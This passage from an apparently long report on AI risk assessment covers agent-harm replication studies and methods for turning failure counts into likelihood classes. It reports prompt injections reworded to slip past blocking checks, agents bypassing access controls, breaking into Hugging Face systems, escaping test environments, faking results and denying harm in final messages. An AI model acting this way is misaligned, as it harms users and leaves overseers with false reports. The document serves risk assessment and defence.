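or about 18 percentage points. In seven replications the control differed from the incident in some other way too, so part of their effect may come from that difference.

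Wang and colleagues also say they reproduced 89% of the 108 replications. That figure includes 23 that only older or weaker models repeated and 16 that worked after changes to the replication or its number of turns. In the main runs, the five current models caused harm in 57 replications, or 53%, which is the more relevant figure for someone assessing an agent built on a current model.

The harm rates are chances per session once the hazard is present. A yearly rate also depends on how often an agent meets such a hazard:

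$$\lambda = n \times e \times p$$

Here $n$ is the number of tasks a year, $e$ the share of tasks that contain a hazard, and $p$ the chance of harm when a hazard is present. Suppose the hypothetical bank gives an agent 10,000 maintenance tasks a year and $p$ is 0.25. The bank can expect 0.5 harmful mistakes a year if one task in 5,000 contains a hazard, and 0.005 a year if one in 500,000 does.

The replications estimate $p$ but not $e$. This estimate may be too high for an average hazard, because each replication copies a situation that had already led to an incident. The estimate also varies by model. On the 63 replications that Claude Sonnet 5.5, a newer model, could run, it caused harm in 12% of sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five models.

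### Prompt injection and malicious components

The replications compare attacks with ordinary hazards in a way that doesn't depend on which incidents the press reports. Each percentage below is the share of sessions that ended in harm when the hazard or attack was present.

| Model | No attacker | Any attacker | Prompt injection | Malicious or altered component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 20% | 16% | 7% | 49% |
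| GPT-5.6-sol | 24% | 26% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 13% | 0% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 32% | 22% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 29% | 37% | 28% | 67% |
| Number of replications | 48 | 60 | 43 | 13 |

Prompt injection caused less harm than hazards without an attacker on all five models, as Wang and colleagues emphasise, although the difference for DeepSeek-V4-Flash is one percentage point. But when all attacks are included, three of the five models did more harm with an attacker than without one.

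Malicious components account for much of this. These are tools, packages or "skills" (add-ons with instructions for the agent) that a user installs. The user asks the agent to set one up, and the agent follows steps written by an attacker. GPT-5.6-luna ran one malicious installer in all three of its sessions. In two of the supported replications, a malicious mail server copies every message, so any email the agent sends counts as harm, and those results measure the component more than the model's judgement.

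The low rates for prompt injection partly reflect progress in the models. In twelve replications of published exploits against real products, the five models caused harm in only two of 180 sessions. The researchers later revised eight of the replications and added details that the original reports had omitted. Five of them then succeeded against GPT-4.1-mini, an older model.

A replication normally reuses the attack described in the report, but a determined attacker can rewrite the text until it works. When the researchers added checks that block particular tools or actions, GPT-5.6-sol caused harm in 6 of 154 sessions. When they changed the form of the harmful action to get around those checks, the model caused harm in 17 of 76. An assessor should therefore treat the table's figures for prompt injection as the chance that a known attack works once, and keep the number and persistence of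 attackers as separate assumptions.

### Misconfiguration or the agent's own mistake

The Replit deletion required both a shared database and an agent that ran a destructive command. The command would have destroyed only test data if the databases had been separate, and a more careful agent would have avoided the loss that day even with a shared database. Investigators could therefore log the incident as either a misconfiguration or an agent error.

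If misconfiguration means that the operator could have prevented the failure with an existing setting, whether this incident qualifies depends on what Replit offered at the time. According to SFist (2025), Masad wrote that the company began rolling out automatic separation of the databases after seeing Lemkin's post. For SaaStr, the shared database looks more like a weakness in the product's design. Replit might reasonably record it as a misconfiguration, because it chose the default.

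Companies and outsiders can disagree about what caused an incident. Journalists blamed an outage at Amazon Web Services on an AI coding tool that had deleted and recreated an environment, while Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls, though both explanations could be correct.

How an assessor classifies incidents has a large effect on the counts. Wrong targets and unchecked authority account for 44 of the 72 incidents with real harm. An assessor who classes all 44 as misconfigurations because tighter permissions might have helped would attribute 61% of the 72 incidents to misconfiguration, while one who looks only at the agent's decision would attribute none to it.

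In the replications, differences between environments explained 75% of the variation in harm, while differences between models explained only 2%. Safeguards such as separate credentials, spending limits and user confirmation reduced harm to between 1% and 7% of sessions, depending on the model. But some safeguards interfere with the agent's work. GPT-5.6-luna finished 94 of 234 tasks without a safeguard and 7 of 27 when a simulated user had to confirm its actions, though the two groups contained different tasks.

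Settings can't explain every case, however. An assistant that tidies an inbox needs permission to delete email, and agents sometimes get around the limits that people set. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) searched 16,586 problem reports about AI coding tools and confirmed 547 safety failures in ordinary use. The agent bypassed an access control or acted without the required permission in 100 of these failures, and broke an explicit instruction in 221.

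Al Hasan and Biswas also list "tool and API misconfiguration" as a factor in 24.5% of the failures, but often the agent itself chose the wrong settings. In one case, a developer asked an agent to set up cloud services for a small dataset. The agent selected an expensive database, and six months later the developer received a bill for $2,400 instead of about $30. Adding the 24.5% to a count of operators' mistakes would therefore mix two different problems. The researchers also removed ordinary setup errors from their sample, so the figure is a poor measure of how often operators misconfigure agents.

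To examine the agents' decisions more directly, Wang and colleagues took 208 sessions that had ended in harm, returned each to the moment just before the harmful step, and let the same model choose again with one thing changed. In 53 sessions, a warning that named the hazard and its consequence at least halved the chance of harm wherever it appeared, which suggests the agent hadn't recognised the danger. In 42 sessions, no change helped, and the agent usually repeated the harmful step even with a warning right in front of it. Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash accounted for 37 of these. Better information would probably have prevented many of the 53 failures, but the 42 are harder to attribute to anything other than the model.

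These cases justify a fourth class, agent error, alongside attack, misconfiguration and drift. An agent error is a failure in which an agent chose a harmful action, the harm did not depend on an attacker, and no existing setting would have prevented the harm while still allowing the task. Suppose the bank's agent deletes customers' scans while clearing out test files. The failure is a misconfiguration if the bank gave the agent access to the customer archive by mistake, but an agent error if the task required access to both the archive and the test files and the agent picked the wrong folder.

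The label shows where the failure arose but not why. An investigator should also record what contributed to it, such as a missing safeguard, an unclear task or a lost instruction, in line with the approach of Ezell and colleagues. Otherwise the bank may replace the model but leave the test folder next to the archive.

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI security evaluation broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. To Hugging Face it was an intrusion, but no attacker had directed the agents, which shows why a separate class for incidents without an attacker is useful even for serious breaches. Weaknesses in the test environment contributed to the breach, as they did in Anthropic's misconfigured security tests. Hundreds of agents took part, but a catalogue counts the event once, so the number of incidents is a poor measure of how many agents went wrong.

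A news report is not enough to establish the cause of such an event. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. An agent's own account is a weak substitute for such an investigation. In the ROGUE-AI replications, Gemini 3.5 Flash ended 77 of 136 harmful sessions with a message that left out or denied the harm.

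## Turning failure counts into rates and likelihood classes

Over the next 18 months, the 40 branches of the hypothetical bank record nine failures from misconfiguration, six from drift and no known attack. With one system per branch, that period covers 40 × 1.5 = 60 system-years, so the failure rates per system per year are 9 ÷ 60 = 0.15 for misconfiguration and 6 ÷ 60 = 0.10 for drift. It is harder to judge how much chance affected these figures and which likelihood class fits each rate.

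The bank counts system-years because a wrong setting or an outdated model affects a branch for as long as the branch uses it. Other systems need other units. Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, suggest counting calls to the algorithm for a model inside a larger product, and miles for a self-driving car. In California tests between December 2017 and November 2019, Waymo reported 224 disengagements and Zoox reported 58, but Zoox's rate per mile was about seven times as high. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, calculate 0.593 disengagements per thousand miles for Zoox and 0.083 for Waymo.

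### How much of a rate could be luck

If failures occur independently and at a constant rate $\lambda$, the number of failures $N$ in an exposure $E$ follows a Poisson distribution:

$$P(N = k) = \frac{(\lambda E)^k\, e^{-\lambda E}}{k!}$$

The lower end of a 95% interval is the rate at which nine or more failures would have a 2.5% chance. The expected count at that rate is 4.1, which gives 4.1 ÷ 60 = 0.07 failures a year. The upper end is the rate at which nine or fewer failures would have a 2.5% chance. The expected count there is 17.1, or 0.28 failures a year.

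| Cause | Failures | Rate per system-year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconfiguration | 9 | 0.15 | 0.07 to 0.28 |
| Drift | 6 | 0.10 | 0.04 to 0.22 |
| Attack | 0 | 0 | Up to 0.05 (one-sided) |

The first two intervals overlap, but that can happen even when the rates differ, so it is better to compare the counts directly. If misconfiguration and drift were equally common, each of the 15 failures would be like a coin toss, and a split of 9 to 6 or more uneven would occur about 61% of the time. The bank therefore has no good reason to call misconfiguration the more common cause. If the split stayed at 60 to 40, the bank would need about 100 failures to rule out chance, or ten years of records at ten failures a year.

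Zero recorded attacks doesn't mean a rate of zero. The chance of no attacks in 60 system-years is $e^{-60\lambda}$, and setting this to 5% gives the upper bound in the table:

$$\lambda_{upper} = \frac{\ln 20}{60} \approx 0.05$$

When no attacks have been recorded, the upper bound on the attack rate is $\ln 20$, or about 3, divided by the exposure. At any higher rate, the chance of recording no attacks would be less than 5%.

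This bound is probably too optimistic because it assumes that the bank would have noticed every successful attack. If the fraud staff notice only one in five, the bound is five times as high, at 0.25 a year. The bound also treats the branches as 40 separate trials, although one good forgery can work at all of them. For that kind of attack, the exposure is closer to one bank for 1.5 years. Three divided by 1.5 is 2, so the record is compatible with up to two successful campaigns a year.

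Misconfigurations can also come in groups. If the nine failures came from three central updates that each affected three branches, the bank has observed only three independent events. The rate per branch is still 0.15, but its interval widens from 0.07–0.28 to 0.03–0.44.

### Adding what the assessor already believed

An assessor usually knows something about the failure rate before the first failure, perhaps from other banks or a supplier's records. Bayesian statistics combines that knowledge with the failure count. The convenient starting point for a failure rate is a gamma distribution. Its parameter $a$ works like a number of earlier failures and $b$ like the exposure in which they occurred, so the prior mean, the estimate before any new data, is $a/b$.

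The gamma prior is proportional to $\lambda^{a-1}e^{-b\lambda}$. The Poisson probability of $n$ failures in exposure $E$ is proportional to $\lambda^{n}e^{-E\lambda}$. Their product is

$$\lambda^{a+n-1}\,e^{-(b+E)\lambda}$$

which is another gamma distribution, with the new failures added to $a$ and the new exposure added to $b$. The updated mean is therefore

$$\frac{a+n}{b+E}$$

Three assessors with different expectations could analyse the bank's record like this:

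| Starting view | $a$ | $b$ | Prior mean | Misconfiguration after 9 failures | Attack after none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.130 | 0.0014 |
| Middle | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.143 | 0.014 |
| High | 3 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.171 | 0.043 |

The prior means differ by a factor of 30. After nine misconfigurations, the highest estimate is only about 30% above the lowest. With no attacks observed ($n = 0$), every attack estimate falls to a seventh of its prior mean, but the highest is still 30 times the lowest, because the updated mean is $a/(b+E)$, which is proportional to the assessor's choice of $a$.

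The record counts against the high view, however. Before seeing any data, an assessor with that view would have put the probability of 60 system-years without an attack at $(10/70)^3$, or about 0.3%. An assessor with the low view would have put it at 82%. Unless the bank is overlooking attacks, the assessor with the high view should reconsider that view rather than report 0.043.

No published survey gives a rate of successful attacks per system-year that could serve as the prior. An assessor can build one by multiplying the number of attempts per system-year by their success rate, but both inputs are judgements. Reporting the attack estimate under two or three priors is therefore more honest than reporting one figure.

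### When failures come in bursts

Nine failures in 18 months average 0.5 a month, whether one occurred every other month or seven occurred in one month and two in the other 17. At that average, the Poisson formula gives a chance of about one in a million of seven or more failures in a given month. Seven failures in one month would therefore probably mean that the failures were connected or the rate had changed.

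Outages at large services come in bursts. *Forecasting Extreme Production Outages in Agile, Big Data and Machine Learning Services* (2025), a Google study, covers three years of outages in machine-learning services with billions of users. The researchers compared daily, weekly and monthly counts with 55 standard distributions. They found that one-parameter models were inadequate and that the beta and wrapped Cauchy distributions, which have two parameters each, fitted total outages best. A Poisson distribution has only one parameter, which sets both the average and the spread. A second parameter allows for months with many more outages than the average suggests.

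Traditional software reliability models assume that a program starts with a fixed number of defects, which engineers gradually remove. In services that change daily or weekly, engineers add new defects while they remove old ones. The tests also improve, so the share of defects they catch changes, and mistakes during releases cause further outages.

A related preprint, *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models* (Yim, 2025), examined seven years of outages at machine-learning services and found that the monthly rate was not constant, with outages falling markedly after about 40 months. Five of the 15 main components accounted for about 77% of the outages, so a single average rate for every component would be wrong for most of them. Even the beta distribution, the best available fit for the daily counts, matched them poorly by a standard test (p = 0.035).

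The Google researchers found that outages from a single cause often came in more extreme bursts than outages overall. Over the last three years of Yim's data, experiments caused 18.6% of outages, migrations 9.0% and machine learning itself 2.9%. More than half of the outages did not fit any of his eight causes. Yearly totals may be easier to predict than individual months, since his best forecast for one cause over a full year had an error below 6%. But he reports outages only as shares of the total, and a bank with nine failures can't expect similar accuracy.

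A simple correction keeps the Poisson model but widens its margin of error. The dispersion $\phi$ is the ratio of the actual variation in the counts to the variation that a Poisson distribution predicts, so a value of 1 means they match. The corrected standard error is the Poisson one multiplied by $\sqrt{\phi}$. Pan and colleagues found a dispersion of 2.03 in Waymo's monthly disengagements. Waymo's rate per mile had seemed to fall by about 2% a month, but after the correction the researchers could not distinguish that fall from no change. The standard error of the bank's misconfiguration rate is $\sqrt{9}/60$, or 0.05, and a dispersion of 2 would raise it to 0.07.

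An average also does not show a steady trend. In the same data, Cruise's disengagements per mile fell by about 7% a month, and the fall remained clear after the correction. By the end of the two years, the fitted rate was about a fifth of its starting value. Cruise's average of 0.120 per thousand miles is therefore too high for its latest cars and too low for its earliest.

### Drift rates and retraining schedules

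With drift, the failure rate may rise as the model ages. Suppose each branch's drift failure rate is $\lambda(t) = 0.2t$ a year, where $t$ is the number of years since training. A new model then has a rate of zero, a six-month-old model a rate of 0.1 and a one-year-old model a rate of 0.2. The expected number of failures is the area under this line. With yearly retraining, each branch can expect

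$$\int_0^1 0.2t\,dt = 0.10$$

drift failures a year. With retraining every six months, it can expect

$$2\int_0^{0.5} 0.2t\,dt = 0.05$$

Retraining twice as often halves the failures because the model never reaches the age when they are most frequent. With retraining every $T$ years, each branch has $0.1T$ drift failures a year.

The bank's six drift failures fit this line, but they would also fit others. If the bank had trained the model at the start of the 18 months and retrained it once after a year, the expected number of drift failures across the 40 branches would have been five, compared with nine without retraining. Six would be unsurprising in either case. To estimate the slope, the bank would have to record the model's age at each failure and collect data on many more failures.

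Retraining can also cause failures. If each retraining has a chance $c$ of causing a failure at a branch, the yearly total is

$$F(T) = 0.1T + \frac{c}{T}$$

With $c = 0.01$, the schedules compare as follows:

| Retraining | Failures from drift | Failures from retraining | Total per branch and year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.110 |
| Every six months | 0.050 | 0.020 | 0.070 |
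| Every three months | 0.025 | 0.040 | 0.065 |
| Monthly | 0.008 | 0.120 | 0.128 |

The total is lowest when $T = \sqrt{c/0.1}$, which means retraining roughly every four months. In this example, monthly retraining gives a higher total than yearly retraining, although it almost eliminates drift failures.

A straight line suits only gradual drift. When the tax office changes its form overnight, the failure rate jumps that day regardless of the model's age, and retraining helps only once the training data include the new form. Kroll and Berzins (2022) raise the same problem for the US Navy in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, asking how anyone can know that a dataset is out of date, given both slow drift and sudden disruption.

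### The NIST scale

Many organisations convert rates into likelihood classes with the *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The guide defines likelihood as "a weighted factor based on a subjective analysis" of the probability that a threat can exploit a weakness. This definition is looser than a failure rate and suits attacks better than accidents.

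The guide has separate tables for adversarial and non-adversarial events. For attacks, the assessor judges how likely an adversary is to start one, on a scale from highly unlikely to almost certain, with no frequencies attached. For errors, accidents and natural events, the scale does include frequencies:

| Class | Non-adversarial events a year |
|---|---|
| Very high | More than 100 |
| High | 10 to 100 |
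| Moderate | 1 to 10 |
| Low | 0.1 to 1 |
| Very low | Less than 0.1 |

Wrong privilege settings are among the guide's 18 examples of non-adversarial events, along with floods and disk errors. Drift isn't, but no adversary sets it off, so the same table is the natural place for it. The bank's rates then fall into these classes:

| Cause | Rate per branch | Class | Rate for all 40 branches | Class |
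|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconfiguration | 0.15 | Low | 6 | Moderate |
| Drift | 0.10 | On the line between low and very low | 4 | Moderate |

A branch manager could report a low likelihood of misconfiguration while head office reports a moderate one, and both would be right because they use different units. Anyone who combines the two reports without noticing this will conclude that head office is riskier.

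The intervals also cross class boundaries. For one branch, the misconfiguration interval is 0.07 to 0.28 failures a year, which runs from very low to low. For the whole bank, it is 2.7 to 11.4, which runs from moderate to high. The bank should therefore report the rate and its interval next to the class.

The attack table has no frequency band for the bound of 0.05. An assessor has to judge the adversary's intentions and then separately rate how likely the attack is to do harm, much like separating attempts from successes. A third scale in the guide grades the evidence that a threat is relevant, with an attack labelled "confirmed" if the organisation has seen it and "expected" if a peer has. A forgery technique that one other bank met once in ten years would count as "expected", which is easy to misread as "likely".

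The FAIR Institute's *Fixing NIST 800-30* criticises the guide for using likelihood terms that can mean different things in different tables. The institute has an interest in the comparison because it promotes a rival method based on estimating probabilities, but the guide's two tables for events support the criticism. "Moderate" means one to ten events a year for an accident but has no stated frequency for an attack.

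### The American military scale

MIL-STD-882E is the US Department of Defense's standard for system safety, and AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* dates the current edition to 27 September 2023. Slides hosted by NDIA, an association of American defence companies, set out the standard's probability levels, with one description for a single item and another for a whole fleet. Older NDIA slides give numerical bounds from the previous version, 882D.

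| Level | One item, over its life | Whole fleet | Bounds for one item in 882D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Likely to happen often | Happens continuously | More than 0.1 |
| Probable | Will happen several times | Will happen frequently | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| Occasional | Likely to happen at some time | Will happen several times | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| Remote | Unlikely but possible | Unlikely, but reasonable to expect | 0.000001 to 0.001 |
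| Improbable | So unlikely that it may never happen | Unlikely but possible | Less than 0.000001 |

A sixth level, "eliminated", is for hazards that can no longer occur.

This standard handles the unit problem better than NIST's table does. It defines an occasional failure as one that happens at some time to a single item and several times in a fleet, so the class can stay the same when the assessor moves from one branch to all 40, as long as the assessor also switches from the item column to the fleet column.

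The numerical bounds are harder to justify. According to the older slides, a committee chose them. The committee had too few levels to make every step a factor of ten, so it jumped from one in a thousand to one in a million. The one-in-a-million bound came from work on munitions, where so low a rate had seemed out of reach. That history gives no reason to think the same bounds suit a document-screening model.

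The verbal and numerical definitions can also put the same failure in different classes. If the bank replaces each branch's system after five years, a branch can expect 0.75 misconfiguration failures over the system's life, and the chance of at least one is 53%. That chance fits the verbal definition of occasional, "likely to happen at some time", but it is above 0.1, which makes the failure frequent under the numerical definition.

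For attacks, the likelihood class depends on the assessor's prior. Using the same record, assessors with low, middle and high priors put the probability of at least one successful attack over five years at about 0.007, 0.07 and 0.19. These probabilities fall into the occasional, probable and frequent classes, respectively.

The range for "occasional" also differs between scales. It runs from 0.001 to 0.1 in Khlaaf's worked example, but its upper limit in 882D is 0.01. A probability of 0.05 is therefore occasional in her example and probable in 882D, so an assessor should always name the scale.

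### Occurrence scores in failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts of a system. Engineers list how each part could fail, why, and with what effect. *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) describes how they then score each failure mode for severity ($S$), occurrence ($O$) and the difficulty of detecting it ($D$). The product is the risk priority number:

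$$RPN = S \times O \times D$$

The scores are ranks, often from 1 to 10. An occurrence score of 4 gives twice the product that a score of 2 does, but the failure may be ten times as frequent or only slightly more frequent. An assessor who starts with a measured rate therefore loses information by turning it into a score.

Some FMEA scales classify failure modes by their share of all failures instead of their frequency. *Criticality Group*, a help page from the software company PTC, calls a failure mode "frequent" if it accounts for more than 20% of an item's total probability of failure, and "occasional" if it accounts for between 1% and 10%. Misconfiguration and drift caused 60% and 40% of the bank's failures, so both are "frequent", whether the bank counts one branch or 40. Both would still be "frequent" if the bank made them a hundred times rarer, because their shares would stay the same.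 Such a scale can rank the causes within one system but can't show whether the system is reliable.

Recent proposals for AI do little to improve the occurrence score. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies FMEA to deceptive alignment, in which a model learns to trick the people who review its answers during training. It rates severity as catastrophic and detection as extremely low, but gives occurrence only as "low but non-zero". It concludes that the extreme overall score justifies significant investment in studying and reducing the risk. That conclusion may be right, but the occurrence rating adds almost no support, because almost any imaginable failure has a low but non-zero chance.

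The 2026 proposal by Pan and colleagues leaves out occurrence, which fits their view that incident reports alone can't provide rates. Their table lists 12 failure modes of AI systems, including drift, unsafe actions and malicious instructions hidden in an agent's surroundings, with typical causes, warning signs and controls for each. An assessor can use the table as a checklist but has to supply the frequencies.

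### Khlaaf's objections to borrowed methods

Khlaaf considers FMEA unsuitable for AI. FMEA was designed for hardware parts that break at random, but she stresses that software failures are systematic. The method also examines one component at a time, so it can miss harm that arises when components each work as designed but interact badly.

She criticises methods from cybersecurity for different reasons. Scoring schemes such as DREAD, which ranks vulnerabilities, give subjective results and were not developed with academic rigour. They are also meant to protect a system from outside threats, whereas a safety assessor wants to prevent the system from harming the world around it.

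In safety-critical software, the established answer to the first problem is to require more rigorous development and testing where a failure would be more dangerous, instead of measuring random failures. Khlaaf warns that this approach only partly carries over to AI, because several of the usual techniques, such as mathematical proofs that a program meets its specification, don't yet have equivalents for machine-learning models.

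She still uses likelihood classes, with five levels from frequent to improbable. She recommends MIL-STD-882E as a basis and wants a separate assessment for each intended use of a model. But her framework has a place for the bank to enter a likelihood and no method for working it out.

Pan and colleagues don't cite Khlaaf, but in effect they reply by arguing that established reliability methods still work for AI if engineers define failure, state the operating conditions and record exposure. Some terms need a wider meaning. For instance, a repair may be a retraining, and exposure may be a number of tool calls. They also accept limits that Khlaaf would probably welcome. For example, they say engineers shouldn't multiply the reliabilities of separate AI agents as if the agents failed independently, because agents built on the same model often fail together.

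The bank's wrong threshold is a systematic fault, since every doubtful payslip passes while the threshold is 0.50. But doubtful payslips arrive unpredictably, so the number of failures in a month can still look random, and the bank can estimate a rate. That rate depends on both the fault and this particular stream of payslips, so another bank with different customers can't rely on it, and neither can this bank if its customers change.

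Khlaaf's objection is therefore strongest against occurrence scores that engineers guess and rates they carry over from one use to another. It is weaker against counting the failures of one system in steady use. Attacks don't occur at a steady rate, so even a good count of past attacks is a poor guide to how likely future ones are.

### When an update makes old counts unusable

Evidence about an AI system expires when the model, the documents it draws on or its tools change, according to Pan and colleagues. They advise engineers to document every such change and retest whatever it affects. If an assessor discarded all failure counts after every update, a frequently updated system would have almost no history. The assessor can keep more of the record by discarding only the counts for failures that the update could have made more or less likely.

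| Change | Misconfiguration count | Drift count | Attack count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on newer data | Keep | Keep, but restart the model's age at zero | Keep the attempts, retest the success rate |
| A different model | Keep if the same team releases it in the same way | Discard | Keep the attempts, discard the success rate |
| More frequent releases | Keep failures per change, discard failures per year | Keep | Keep |
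| Access for a new group of users | Keep if the settings stay the same | Discard if their documents differ | Discard |

These judgements are about the bank, and another system may need different ones. They also depend on knowing that a change happened. A provider can alter a hosted model without notice, as Chauvin and colleagues' audit suggests, so the bank should replay old scans every week and note any change in the scores beside its failure counts.

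Frequent replacement weakens the evidence from a clean record. If the bank installs a different model every six months, each version runs for only 20 system-years. Even if no attack succeeds, the 95% upper bound on that version's rate of successful attacks is 3 ÷ 20 = 0.15 a year, three times the bound from the full 18 months. To reach 0.05 within six months, the bank would need 120 branches.

When an update changes a system only partly, the assessor can give the old record a reduced weight $w$ between 0 and 1. The updated mean becomes

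$$\frac{a + w\,n_{old} + n_{new}}{b + w\,E_{old} + E_{new}}$$

Suppose the bank changes its release process, then records one misconfiguration in the next 20 system-years. With the middle prior ($a = 1$, $b = 10$), the estimate is 0.122 a year if the nine old failures count in full, 0.108 if they count half and 0.067 if the bank ignores them. On NIST's scale, the likelihood for one branch is low if the old failures count in full or half, and very low if the bank ignores them. The bank has to choose the weight by judgment, so it should do so before anyone sees the resulting class.

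## How assumed likelihoods change a risk assessment

The hypothetical bank's record of 60 system-years without a known attack is consistent with a rate of one successful attack per thousand system-years, but also with a rate 50 times as high. Attacks are the smallest of the bank's three risks if it assumes the lower rate, but several times larger than the other two combined if it assumes the higher one.

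### Expected losses at one branch

Suppose a misconfiguration failure costs the bank $20,000, a drift failure $50,000 and a successful attack $1 million. The bank has counted its misconfiguration and drift failures, but it has to assume an attack rate. The low rate below, 0.001 a year, is a guess that would mean one successful attack somewhere in the bank every 25 years. The middle rate, 0.0083, follows a common statistical convention of counting half a failure when a record has none (0.5 ÷ 60). The high rate, 0.05, is the 95% upper bound from the same record.

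| Cause | Failures per branch and year | Loss per failure | Expected loss per branch and year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconfiguration | 0.15 | $20,000 | $3,000 |
| Drift | 0.10 | $50,000 | $5,000 |
| Attack, low rate | 0.001 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Attack, middle rate | 0.0083 | $1,000,000 | $8,300 |
| Attack, high rate | 0.05 | $1,000,000 | $50,000 |

A branch's total expected loss is $9,000, $16,300 or $58,000 a year, and attacks account for 11%, 51% or 86% of it.

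An assessor could also give each attack rate a weight. With 60% on the low rate, 30% on the middle and 10% on the high, the weighted average is about 0.0081 a year, or an expected loss of $8,100. Of that, $5,000 comes from the high rate, even though the assessor considered it unlikely, so colleagues who disagree about the result should discuss the 10% weight first.

### The rate at which the ranking changes

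An assessor who can't defend any single attack rate can instead work out which rate would change the conclusion. Attacks cost as much as drift when

$$\lambda^* \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 5{,}000, \quad \text{so} \quad \lambda^* = 0.005$$

Attacks are the largest risk above a rate of 0.005 a year per branch and the smallest below 0.003, where they cost less than misconfiguration. A rate of 0.005 per branch means one successful attack every five years across the whole bank. The fraud team can probably say whether it expects more or fewer than that, even if it can't choose between 0.001 and 0.0083.

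Waiting for data would take much longer. Ruling out a rate of 0.005 with 95% confidence requires $\ln 20 \div 0.005$, or about 600 system-years without an attack. That would take 40 branches 15 years, during which the model, the forgers and the documents would all change. If staff notice only one successful attack in five, it would take 75 years.

The break-even attack rate also depends on the other inputs. If an attack costs $250,000 instead of $1 million, the rate rises to 0.02. The drift rate's margin of error runs from 0.04 to 0.22 failures a year, so even with the attack cost held at $1 million, the break-even attack rate could be between 0.002 and 0.011.

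The largest risk isn't always the best one to spend money on. Suppose the bank can buy a drift monitor that prevents 60% of drift failures or a forgery check that prevents half of successful attacks, and each costs $2,000 per branch per year. The monitor saves $3,000. The forgery check saves $500, $4,150 or $25,000, depending on the assumed attack rate, and pays for itself above 0.004 attacks a year. The monitor pays for itself above 0.067 drift failures a year. That threshold is within the margin of error of the estimated drift rate, so even a purchase based on counted failures could turn out to be a mistake.

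### Forty separate faults or one shared fault

Two systems can have the same expected loss but very different losses in a bad year. Misconfiguration costs the bank an average of $3,000 per branch a year, or $120,000 across its 40 branches. If the branches fail independently, this means about six failures a year at $20,000 each. If one central settings file controls all 40 branches and goes wrong 0.15 times a year, each fault costs 40 × $20,000 = $800,000, and the expected loss is still 0.15 × $800,000 = $120,000 a year.

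| | Independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly loss | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Chance of a year without any loss | 0.2% | 86% |
| Loss that the bank stays within in at least 95% of years | $200,000 | $800,000 |
| Chance of losing at least $800,000 in a year | Practically zero | 14% |

The 14% is $1 - e^{-0.15}$. A bank that has set aside $500,000 for such losses is safe if its faults are independent, but if they are shared, it has about a one in seven chance each year of running out of that money.

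Even if the bank has recorded nine scattered failures, its own record can't rule out a shared fault that would stop every branch at once. If such faults occur 0.15 times a year, the chance of seeing none in 18 months is 80%. Khlaaf argues that software failures are systematic, which suggests assuming that identical copies will fail together unless something separates them.

A trial release is one way to separate them. Suppose the bank installs each update at one branch first and catches 80% of the bad ones there. Those cost $20,000 each, and the rest still cost $800,000. The expected loss falls to

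$$0.15 \times (0.8 \times 20{,}000 + 0.2 \times 800{,}000) = 26{,}400$$

dollars a year, and the chance of losing $800,000 falls to 3%. A risk assessment that records only the number of bad updates would give the bank no credit for the trial.

One cause can also make another more likely. If the acceptance threshold is wrong 2% of the time, and forgeries are ten times as likely to succeed while it is wrong, the middle attack rate rises by 0.02 × 9 × 0.0083, or about 0.0015 a year. That adds $1,500 to a branch's expected loss, so preventing wrong thresholds saves that much more than the misconfiguration row shows. An assessment that treats every weakness separately misses such effects. DSIT's 2024 assessment of cyber risks to AI deliberately evaluated each vulnerability without considering its relationship to the others.

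### What a risk matrix does to these figures

Many organisations put likelihood classes along one side of a grid and severity classes along the other, then colour each cell by priority. Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that such a grid can give very different risks the same rating, and can even rate the smaller of two risks higher.

Both happen when the bank's figures are put on a simple grid. Suppose likelihood is "high" at 0.1 or more failures a year and severity is "high" at $50,000 or more. A risk is red if both are high, amber if only one is, and green if neither is. Attacks are amber at all three assumed rates, although their expected loss ranges from $1,000 to $50,000. Drift is red, with an expected loss of $5,000. At the high attack rate, the bank would therefore give drift priority over attacks, even though the expected loss from drift is one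 tenth as large.

Cox found that risk matrices do worst when frequent failures cause small losses and rare ones cause large losses, and can then be worse than choosing at random. The bank's risks follow this pattern, as do those of many owners of AI systems.

A finer grid helps only partly. If every class spans a factor of ten and the assessor scores each risk by adding the ranks of its two classes, attacks at the high rate now correctly come first. But misconfiguration, drift and attacks at the two lower rates all get the same score, although their expected losses range from $1,000 to $8,300. A risk that scores one point higher than another can still be up to ten times smaller, because each risk could be anywhere within its two classes. The order is guaranteed to be right only when the scores differ by at least two points.

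Cox also objected that the colours are a poor guide to spending because they don't show what a control costs or how much loss it prevents. A matrix can still usefully index a long list of risks if the rates and losses behind each cell are available, but the assessor should base decisions on those figures rather than the colours.

### When attackers respond to defences

In another 2008 paper, on terrorism, Cox criticized the formula "risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence". Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that it succeeds, and consequence is the resulting loss. One of his objections is that multiplying the averages of the three factors gives the wrong answer when the factors are correlated.

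Suppose half of the attempts on the bank come from amateurs, who succeed 1% of the time and take $100,000, and half from professionals, who succeed 9% of the time and take $1.9 million. The average success rate is 5% and the average loss is $1 million, which suggests $50,000 per attempt. The correct figure is

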